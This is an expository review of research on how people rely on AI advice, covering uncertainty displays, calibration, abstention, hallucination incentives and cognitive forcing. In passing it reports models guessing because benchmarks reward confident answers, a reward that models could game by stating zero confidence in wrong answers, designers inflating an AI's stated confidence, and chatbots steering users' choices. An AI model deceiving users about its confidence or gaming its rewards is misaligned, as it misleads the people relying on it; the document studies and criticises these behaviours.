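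In Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues' *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 600 people labelled photographs by choosing from a very large list of categories. On ordinary photographs, prediction sets (lists of possible labels) were no better than the AI's best guess or its top ten guesses, and sometimes worse. On photographs distorted with blur, frost or snow, the sets improved accuracy. The distortion made the AI's confidence percentages misleading, but the sets grew longer and still usually contained the right label.

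This is a real advantage, but it concerns epistemic uncertainty, since the AI had not learned from distorted pictures and a person could often still see what was in them. Sets could also become unwieldy, with more than 30 labels for about one in ten of the 25,000 ordinary photographs held back for testing.

Designers could build prediction sets to suit the person using them, instead of aiming for sets that contain the right answer at a fixed rate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) found that this improved accuracy, but its experiments used simulated experts. None of these studies used outcomes that nobody could know.

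### Wide intervals, and why they are wide

For a quantity such as a price, the equivalent of a prediction set is an interval. Holstein and colleagues used intervals in two experiments, each with 80 people, to test whether people respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Both experiments used the house-price task described earlier.

In the first experiment, participants estimated the prices of 12 houses before and after seeing the AI's interval for each. The intervals ranged from 3% to 90% either side of the midpoint. In a tutorial, half of the participants were told that the width came from "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and the other half that it came from "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Only people who passed a comprehension check could continue.

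People gave the midpoint less weight as the intervals widened. The decline was somewhat steeper in the epistemic group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The weight of advice also depended on whether a person's first estimate was already inside the interval. If it was, the weight was only about 0.3 and hardly changed with the interval's width. If it wasn't, and the interval was narrow, the weight was nearly 0.9. This can mislead people, because a less certain prediction has a wider interval, which is more likely to contain their first estimate and so seem to confirm it. For example, an interval from 10 to 190 pence contains almost any guess about a share that trades at around 100 pence.

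In the second experiment, participants saw 16 houses. Everyone saw an interval, and half also saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was similar in both groups, with a mean weight of 0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw the ratings, the mean weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The median in the latter case was 0, so people ignored the advice completely at least half of the time.

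Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of the two kinds of uncertainty at any level, but an exploratory analysis suggested that people who saw the ratings rejected advice outright more often when either kind was high.

The researchers did not test whether any of this reliance was appropriate, but the way they produced the advice allows a partial answer. By the earlier formula for the best weight, people should give an AI's forecast less weight when its own error grows, but not when noise makes everybody's forecast worse.

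In the first experiment, the researchers set the AI's midpoint by shifting each house's true price up or down by 0.75 times the stated uncertainty, so it was off by 7.5% at 10% uncertainty and by 67.5% at 90%. A wider interval meant worse advice in both groups, even the one whose tutorial had attributed the uncertainty to the data. If a participant's own estimates were typically off by 40%, the best weight to give the AI's would be 0.97 at 10% uncertainty, 0.53 at 50% and 0.26 at 90%. People in both groups were therefore right to rely less on the AI when its interval was wide, although the aleatoric group could not have known that.

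In the second experiment, the AI's error grew with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatoric uncertainty, so only the epistemic rating was a reason to give the advice less weight. People responded to both. When their first estimate was outside the interval and epistemic uncertainty was very low, the fitted weight on the advice fell from 0.83 to 0.56 as aleatoric uncertainty went from very low to very high. This looks like under-reliance, because the advice was no less accurate on average. Under the same formula for the AI's error, ignoring the advice completely when both ratings were very high is also hard to justify.

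In a two-stage experiment reported in *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing none, but aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more, a difference that Holstein and colleagues did not find. If the randomness affected people's own predictions as much as the AI's, aleatoric uncertainty should have reduced reliance less than the other kind. The result does fit Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that people turn away from algorithms in noisy domains.

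More detail about uncertainty isn't necessarily better. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. They conclude that a moderate level best supports appropriate reliance, but the mechanisms they report only weakly support this. Moderate and high levels both improved people's understanding of the AI and the mental effort involved, the two factors that accounted for the effect on reliance. The high level did not make the AI seem more transparent, but perceived transparency did not account for any of that effect. The study also tested diagnosis, where questions have fixed answers, so its findings may not apply when outcomes are highly uncertain.

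This is difficult partly because the investor has two decisions to make. She should decide how far to follow the AI by comparing its own error with hers, and how much money to risk by considering the total uncertainty, including the noise. A single interval doesn't separate the AI's error from the noise. Showing only epistemic uncertainty would help her weigh the forecast, but might lead her to bet far too much on it.

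### Does she know how good she is?

Even a perfect probability from the AI is not enough, because people must compare it with their own chance of being right. If the AI gives its forecast a 60% chance of being right, the investor should follow it if she is right 55% of the time in such cases, but not if she is right 70% of the time. People do use their own confidence in this way. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps only if people are more confident when they are more likely to be right.

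*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that a person's confidence and an AI's can clash even when the AI is calibrated. A sensible investor becomes more willing to buy as either her own confidence in a price rise or the AI's increases. But suppose prices rise only 50% of the time when she is fairly confident and the AI's confidence is 70%, and 65% of the time when she is unsure and the AI's confidence is 60%. If buying is worthwhile only when the chance of a rise is above 60%, she should buy only in the second case, but no sensible rule would have her do that because both she and the AI are more confident in the first.

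The size of the worst such reversal, 15 percentage points in this example, measures how badly the two fit together:

$$\text{misalignment} = \max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \big[P(Y=1 \mid a, h) - P(Y=1 \mid a', h')\big]$$

Here $a$ and $h$ are the AI's and the person's confidence that the price will rise, and $Y=1$ means it does. If there are no reversals, at least one sensible rule is the best possible rule. Designers can reduce reversals by multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's figure separately at each level of the person's confidence. The adjusted figure is still calibrated.

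Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 703 people, in one of the few experiments here in which the outcome was truly unpredictable. In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of the drawn card and gave their confidence. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers judged each guess by whether it matched the pile's majority colour, so a guess could count as good even if the drawn card was the other colour.

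The researchers changed the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among participants whose first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned groups made the best final guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. But the groups had seen different cards, so this doesn't show that a better display would help as much. A fairer test compared two groups who saw equally misleading cards, only one of which was shown realigned AI figures. The realigned figures raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points, and the evidence for this increase was weak among people whose first guess was wrong.

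The biased cards also show that the assumption about self-knowledge can fail without anyone being at fault. Participants' confidence depended on the cards they saw, and they couldn't tell that those cards were misleading.

### Accurate figures or effective ones

A designer could also have the AI exaggerate its confidence, which might help if people give good advice too little weight. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to an AI's stated confidence, then worked out which confidence levels to show to get the best final answers. On four tasks involving images, text and tables, people did better when a well-calibrated AI appeared more confident than it was.

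The measure of "better" included both people's accuracy and their confidence in their final answers. When an outcome is unpredictable, extra confidence is a benefit only if the odds justify it. The exaggeration also suits people who would otherwise rely on the AI too little. People who already accept most of what a chatbot tells them, as many participants in the film and puzzle experiments did, would need the opposite adjustment.

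The main objection is that adjusted figures mislead people, and the harm can extend beyond the decision the designer intended to influence. Suppose a forecast has a 70% chance of being right, but the display shows 85% so that an investor will follow it. The exaggeration may help her if she only has to choose between the AI's forecast and her own worse one. But she might also use the figure to decide whether to take a position that gains £100 if the forecast is right and loses £300 if it is wrong. She would expect to gain £40 on average based on the 85% figure, when at the true 70% she would lose an average of £20.

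One argument for adjusting the AI's stated confidence is that people already distort the figures they see, so an accurate number can still leave them with an inaccurate impression. This argument is strongest when a person makes one kind of decision repeatedly and can see how it turns out. It is weaker for our investor, who may use the same percentage to decide whether to buy, how much to buy and when to sell, and who would need a few dozen outcomes to notice that "85%" forecasts come true only 70% of the time. A more honest way to increase her reliance would be to show her the unadjusted 70% alongside how often investors like her are right without the AI.

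## AI that withholds advice or admits ignorance

If the investor can't make good use of a percentage, a designer could have the AI abstain, meaning decline to give advice on a particular case, when its forecast would probably harm her. Abstention helps only if the AI can identify its own poor forecasts, if she decides at least as well without them, and if its abstentions don't lead her to misuse the forecasts she does get. Most research has gone into identifying the poor forecasts. When outcomes are unpredictable, it is less clear that she is better off without them.

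### What counts as abstention

Suppose the investor asks whether a share will rise next week, and the AI replies that it can't give a useful forecast. That is abstention. Some other replies look similar but work differently:

- A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it will rise", still contains advice.
- A safety refusal withholds an answer because it might cause harm or break a rule, however accurate it would be.
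- A clarifying question, such as "When will you need the money?", postpones the advice until she has supplied something the AI lacks.
- Deferral follows a rule that sends certain cases to a person, so it depends on how good the person is as well as how good the AI is.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually have some explanation of when an AI system gives advice, and they interpret its silence accordingly. An investor who believes that the AI gives advice only when it can help will interpret silence differently from one who thinks the app has crashed.

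### How a system learns to defer

A simple deferral rule can be learned from past cases in three steps:

1. For each case, collect the information the AI had, its answer, the answer of a person working without it, and the outcome.
2. Use these records to estimate, from the information available to the AI, how likely the AI is to be right and how likely the person is.
3. Send a new case to the person if the person is more likely to be right.

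In the earlier example of 100 shares, the ideal rule would leave the 40 with takeover rumours to the investor. But the AI hasn't read the rumours, so it can defer on those shares only if its own data include something that tends to accompany such rumours, such as unusually heavy trading.

If the person sees the advice and still makes the final decision, the rule should instead compare how often she is right with the advice and without it, which requires records of decisions made both ways. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Noti and Chen, who trained a system to advise only when its advice was likely to help. They also cite their own earlier work, which tailored such a system to each person's strengths.

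Human accuracy is hard to measure when outcomes are noisy. You need about 400 decisions to tell someone who is right 55% of the time from someone who is guessing, because only then does the margin of error shrink to about five percentage points. An investor making one decision a week would take nearly eight years to reach that number, and the rule needs separate estimates for different kinds of share. Pooling many investors' records would be quicker, but the rule would then suit the average investor. Some outcomes are also missing, since a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

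### Why language models guess

Most chatbots have no record of how well their users perform. Whether they decline to answer depends largely on how developers train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out someone's birthday that way. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model that has just finished pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

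Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, which favors models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

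In a later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers give an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

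### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a chance $c$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

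This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, which the 2025 paper mistakenly gives as 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The film experiments described earlier used the same kind of scheme with a threshold of 0.5.

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

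They also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, it raised all four models' scores. Developers who compare models on accuracy alone would therefore have a reason to reject a method that reduces errors.

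### Training for calibrated confidence

A developer can also train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns a reward that depends on both. In the version that uses squared error, with $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

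$$y - (q-y)^2$$

If the answer really has a chance $c$ of being right, the expected reward is $2cq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = c$, so the model does best by stating the true chance. The expected reward is then $c^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward matter. If the reward were only $-(q-y)^2$, a model could get the maximum by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results much like this. Models rewarded only for the accuracy of their stated confidence were almost perfectly calibrated but got fewer than 1% of the questions right. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 44% right, with an average gap of 46 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The best of the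 other rewards produced 72% right answers and a gap of six points.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user puts in the question. They trace the failure of an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues to a routine step in training. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If some of the answers are wrong and the rest are abstentions, a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model can't learn to be more careful when the threshold is higher.

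He and colleagues removed that step and adjusted the penalties to keep training stable. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. This is a clear improvement, although 81% is still below the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

The method worked least well at getting the model to abstain on factual recall questions, where the usual problem is that the model doesn't know the answer. The larger model's accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 21 percentage points on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and by 37 on a version of SimpleQA. It almost always met the threshold on school-level maths problems.

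None of these tests involved unpredictable outcomes, but rewards for calibrated confidence could also work for such outcomes, because a developer can score a forecast of 55% once the outcome is known. He and colleagues cite Bereket and Leskovec, who found that the same division step makes models overconfident about chance outcomes and that removing it reduces this overconfidence.

### What developers ask of their models

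The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions as ways to limit the harm from errors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version made expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions guidelines, its lowest level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update in August added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The company ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues note that this ranking is vague because it doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers.

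Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* describes how Anthropic asks its models to be calibrated as part of being honest. Calibration suits unpredictable outcomes better than a rule about when to answer, because a calibrated model can still give a forecast of 55%.

Developers also have to consider users who come to depend on a model. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from dependence, a lasting pattern in which people let AI replace their own judgement and learning. An investor might follow good advice every week and still lose the ability to invest without it. Anthropic's guidance is that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*).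 That standard would allow the AI to pick shares for someone who doesn't want to learn how, but someone who is trying to learn needs a different kind of help.

### Should an AI withhold a 55% forecast?

Suppose an AI gives a share a 55% chance of rising next week. The forecast is calibrated, and nobody could do better with the information available. If the AI answers only when it is at least 75% confident, it will withhold this forecast, and in a noisy market it may withhold nearly every other one.

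Yet the forecast is useful. If the investor made 100 bets of £100 at even odds on forecasts like this, she would win 55 and lose 45 on average, gaining £1,000 before dealing costs. Guessing would gain her nothing on average.

The threshold goes wrong because it gives "I don't know" a score of zero, as if nothing happened when the AI stayed silent. But the investor may still have to decide. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $L$. If the AI is right with probability $a$ and she is right with probability $h$, the benefit of following the AI instead of her own judgement is

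$$[a - (1-a)L] - [h - (1-h)L] = (a-h)(1+L)$$

The AI's forecast is therefore worth following whenever $a$ is greater than $h$, however costly a mistake would be. The cost matters when she can also choose not to trade, because it determines how confident she needs to be before trading. An AI that applies its own confidence threshold makes this choice for her, even though she knows her finances better than the AI does and could apply the threshold herself if she knew the probability.

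It also helps to ask the AI for a probability. No one can be sure whether a share will rise, for example, but the AI may give a very good estimate of how likely that is, such as 55%.

Abstention makes more sense when the AI lacks relevant knowledge. If interest rates jump to a level missing from its data, its 55% forecast may be little better than a random number. The investor could give the forecast less weight, but she may not know how poor it is, and the earlier evidence suggests that people adjust the weight too little.

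Suppose she always moves halfway to the AI's numerical estimate. Using the earlier notation, and leaving out the noise in the price, her expected squared error is $(v_H + v_{AI})/4$ with the AI's help and $v_H$ without it. She is better off without the estimate if

$$v_{AI} > 3\,v_H$$

If her error variance is 4, the AI should withhold its advice once its own error variance exceeds 12. Noise in the outcome doesn't affect this threshold, just as it doesn't affect the best weight, so a volatile market is no reason to withhold advice. Unfamiliar conditions can be, because they can increase the AI's own error.

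To follow such a rule, an AI has to distinguish ignorance from chance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that language models lack a mechanism for this. Training on questions with fixed answers may not provide one, because low confidence on those questions nearly always means that the model lacks knowledge. A confidence threshold treats a model's 55% confidence in a birthday the same as its 55% forecast for a share price, although better information would settle the birthday and might not change the forecast. A better policy for forecasts would be to abstain when the case is unlike the AI's data and otherwise to give the probability, even if it is close to 50%.

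### How people respond to silence

Even when an AI is right to withhold advice, doing so could cause harm if it makes people ignore good advice later. Wolczynski and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test how people respond when an AI abstains. They recruited 600 people online and analysed results from the 455 who passed their checks. Of these, 242 had an AI that sometimes abstained and 213 had one that always gave advice.

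Each participant made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or dividing up an investment. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good by established financial principles. The experiment had two stages, and participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

In the abstention group, the AI displayed "No advice available" for two of decisions three to six. The researchers told this group that the AI would give recommendations when its input was judged beneficial, but they picked the two decisions at random. In the other group, the AI recommended an alternative good option for those two decisions. For the last two decisions, the AI in both groups recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

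| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | -5.3 points |

*Share of recommendations that people accepted in the last two decisions.*

Abstention made people who felt expert more willing to accept advice. The others became less willing, though that fall could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for other factors, the effects in the two groups differed by 19 percentage points (p = 0.014). Those who didn't feel expert outnumbered those who did by about three to one, so the two effects roughly cancel out, and a company that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention made no difference. People's actual accuracy, unlike how expert they felt, didn't predict how they responded.

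Among people who felt expert, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. In these cases, those who always got advice accepted 57% of it before the point where abstentions could begin and 41% afterwards. With abstention, the share rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own view. People who considered themselves experts reported less of this burden with abstention (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 without it), while the others reported no change. But the researchers measured the burden after the decisions, and they estimate that reducing it raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points out of a total of about 15, so most of the effect is still unexplained.

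The researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with people and how much of its advice they later accepted. They checked this because the group that always got advice might have become irritated when the AI sometimes urged them to abandon a good choice.

The AI's recommendations were sound in both groups, so better advice can't explain the results, but accepting more advice could also never do harm. With abstention, people who felt expert made more accurate final choices relative to the others, as one would expect if they followed more advice that was always good. The experiment did not test whether they would also have accepted more bad advice. It also did not test abstention that depends on the AI's uncertainty, where people could learn something from its silence.

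The decisions were also more like hard questions with fixed answers than predictions of uncertain outcomes, since financial principles identified the good options in advance. The lack of feedback does resemble the investor's position on the day she has to decide. But she will see next week's price, and if a share rises sharply after the AI stays silent, she may feel that it let her down.

### Asking a question first

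When the missing information is about the user, the AI can ask for it instead of abstaining. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how asking affects the way people treat the answer that follows. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, with requirements that the AI's plan had to meet. For half of the people, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person saw broke one of the requirements, and people could discover this by checking the plan against the brief.

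People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the sound plans (76% against 61%) and spent less time reading (55 seconds against 81). Some of the higher acceptance may be reasonable, because their plans followed the preferences they had stated, while the other group's followed preferences picked at random. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they identified the broken requirement.

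More worryingly, people who had answered the AI's questions identified the flaw 23% of the time when it was in a part of the plan the AI had asked about, compared with 37% when it was in another part. Their answers had told the AI their preferences but gave them no reason to think it had met the other requirements.

An investor could make a similar mistake by trusting an AI's forecast of next week's price more because it asked when she will need her money and how much she can afford to lose. Her answers should improve its advice on how much to invest, but they contain no information about next week's price.

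## Pauses and other forms of added effort

Answering an AI's questions made people readier to accept its plans. Some designers have tried the opposite, which is to slow people down before they can accept anything. They call this cognitive forcing, meaning a design that interrupts quick acceptance and pushes the person to think about the decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. With an AI adviser, the interruption might be a delay before the advice appears, a button the person has to press to see it, or a box in which she has to give a reason. (The two-stage process is also a form of cognitive forcing.)

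The approach assumes that people accept advice too quickly, and that thinking longer would help them tell good advice from bad. The second assumption, which the two standard remedies share, is doubtful for our investor, because extra time can only help her use what is knowable today. She might remember a takeover rumour, or notice that the AI used last year's results. If there is nothing like that to find, a pause may make her doubt the advice, but it won't help her judge it.

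### The 2021 comparison

Most work in this area starts from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

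- In the "wait" design, a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- In the "on demand" design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In the "update" design, people chose for themselves first and could then change their answer.

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who used these designs followed the suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it straight away.

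| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown straight away | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

*Share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures marked "about" follow from the other two columns, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.*

Overall, though, people did no better with forcing than without it. They got more questions right when the AI was wrong, but they seem to have lost nearly as much by rejecting good suggestions. Both groups would have scored 75% on this part of the task by always following the AI.

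Users also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for companies that sell investment apps. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate this extra effort, but consumers to abandon systems that require it.

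Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a stable trait that *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes as willingness to do demanding thinking when it isn't required. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers (both the ingredient and its replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance. The two groups' gains were closer for the ingredient alone, at 21 and 17 percentage points. So forcing seems to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking to work out a complete answer. Those people also liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simpler ones.

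### The trade against under-reliance

Critics of friction say that it trades over-reliance for under-reliance. As with checking an explanation, the balance depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose forcing raises the share of right decisions by $g$ percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by $l$ points when the AI is right. It then helps overall only if $g/l$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the AI's chance of being right. In the meal experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, so $g/l$ had to be greater than three. With $g$ at 19 and $l$ at about 5, forcing raised the overall share of right decisions by about one point. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, $g/l$ would have had to be greater than nine, and the same effects would have lowered the overall share.

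The investor's case is harder because she can't tell which forecasts will fail, so $g$ and $l$ are equal. If her AI is right 60% of the time and a pause makes her reject an extra 10% of its forecasts, her share of right decisions falls by two percentage points.

This objection doesn't apply where people can find the errors. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation benefited mainly when that recommendation was wrong. But experts had settled the answers to those cases in advance.

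### Does waiting help, or only thinking?

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing designs, so their experiment can't show whether the delay itself helped. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a delay from the effect of having to make an argument first, in an experiment with 398 people who wrote essays about the four-day working week. In one group, a chatbot would only coach people until their essay contained a position and a supporting claim, after which it would also write text for them. In another, the chatbot would write text after the same delay, whatever the person had written by then.

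Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages, without AI help. People who had unlocked the chatbot through their own work spotted errors about as accurately as people who had simply waited, and finished faster. This suggests the waiting itself isn't what helps, although Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random. This interpretation also fits Shaw and Nave's finding that a time limit didn't reliably change how well people told good advice from faulty advice.

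More effort isn't always better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave the person to work out the rest, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation. But *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were less effective than showing the complete solution. That would make sense if people benefit from being able to check an answer rather than from the work of checking it.

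Poonsiriwong and colleagues found something similar when they tested warnings on 150 people whom a chatbot was steering towards particular choices. Warning people at the moment of steering cut the share of steered recommendations they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, so the extra work brought no detectable benefit.

What people have to think about may matter more. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing designs for AI-written plans, in which a chatbot lists the steps it will take before producing a document. They gave 214 people five writing tasks and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. One group had to say what the AI must have assumed when it chose a particular step. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group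 did both, and a fourth did neither.

People asked to look for assumptions accepted flawed plans less often than people asked to consider what might fail, though participants rated this second, "what if" question as more helpful. Neither question, nor the two together, differed significantly from asking nothing. The paper's abstract goes slightly further than these results when it calls the assumptions question the most effective at reducing over-reliance.

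In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions were significantly less accurate than people who answered no question. This analysis reverses the order of all four groups in the raw data, as well as the raw finding that people were less accurate on the tasks with errors. One possible explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the adjusted results would support the abstract, but this explanation needs to be checked.

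The assumptions question does look well suited to forecasts, because people can often check an assumption before the outcome is known. If the investor sees that a forecast is based on interest rates staying the same, she can compare that with this morning's news. Nobody seems to have tested the question on forecasts. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on plans, where all the errors could be found at the time.

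### A failure in a forecasting task

The most relevant negative result comes from Vejandla and colleagues' 2026 study of decisions about violence risk in psychiatric cases. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into the decisions of 373 people, particularly those low in need for cognition.

Whether someone will become violent depends on the future, so predicting it is much closer to the investor's problem than to judging a photograph of a meal. That uncertainty may not be why forcing failed, however, because the result concerns bias, which is hard to see in a single case. Bias is a pattern across many cases, such as recommending harsher treatment for one group of patients, so a person who thinks hard about one recommendation may find nothing wrong with it. The study therefore counts against forcing as a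 remedy for biased advice about the future, but it leaves open how forcing affects the accuracy of forecasts.

An earlier experiment suggests that the form of the advice can matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended an action, they chose the police more often for emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When a biased AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

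### Stepping in when trust is extreme

One reply to the charge of under-reliance is that a designer can apply friction selectively. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, built a system that changes its behaviour only when a person trusts the AI a great deal or very little. Each participant worked through 30 questions, and each question went as follows:

1. The person answered alone.
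2. The AI showed its answer and its confidence. If the person's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, it added an explanation supporting its answer. If the rating was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong.
3. The person gave a final answer and learned what the right answer was.
4. The person rated their trust in the AI again, from 0 to 10.

The participants were members of the public answering science questions and doctors choosing between four diagnoses. Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

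Srinivasan and Thomason report that supporting explanations shown when trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, and that counter-explanations shown when trust was high improved accuracy by up to 20%. Both figures cover only questions on which the person and the AI had disagreed, and the gains across all disagreements were smaller. Their measure of inappropriate reliance adds the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted, so a 38% reduction does not mean 38% fewer mistakes.

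Showing explanations selectively seems to have helped, since explanations on every question did less good than explanations at the right moments. Supporting explanations on every question made the doctors less accurate. The approach also worked when a real language model replaced the simulated AI. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8% at moments of very high or very low trust.

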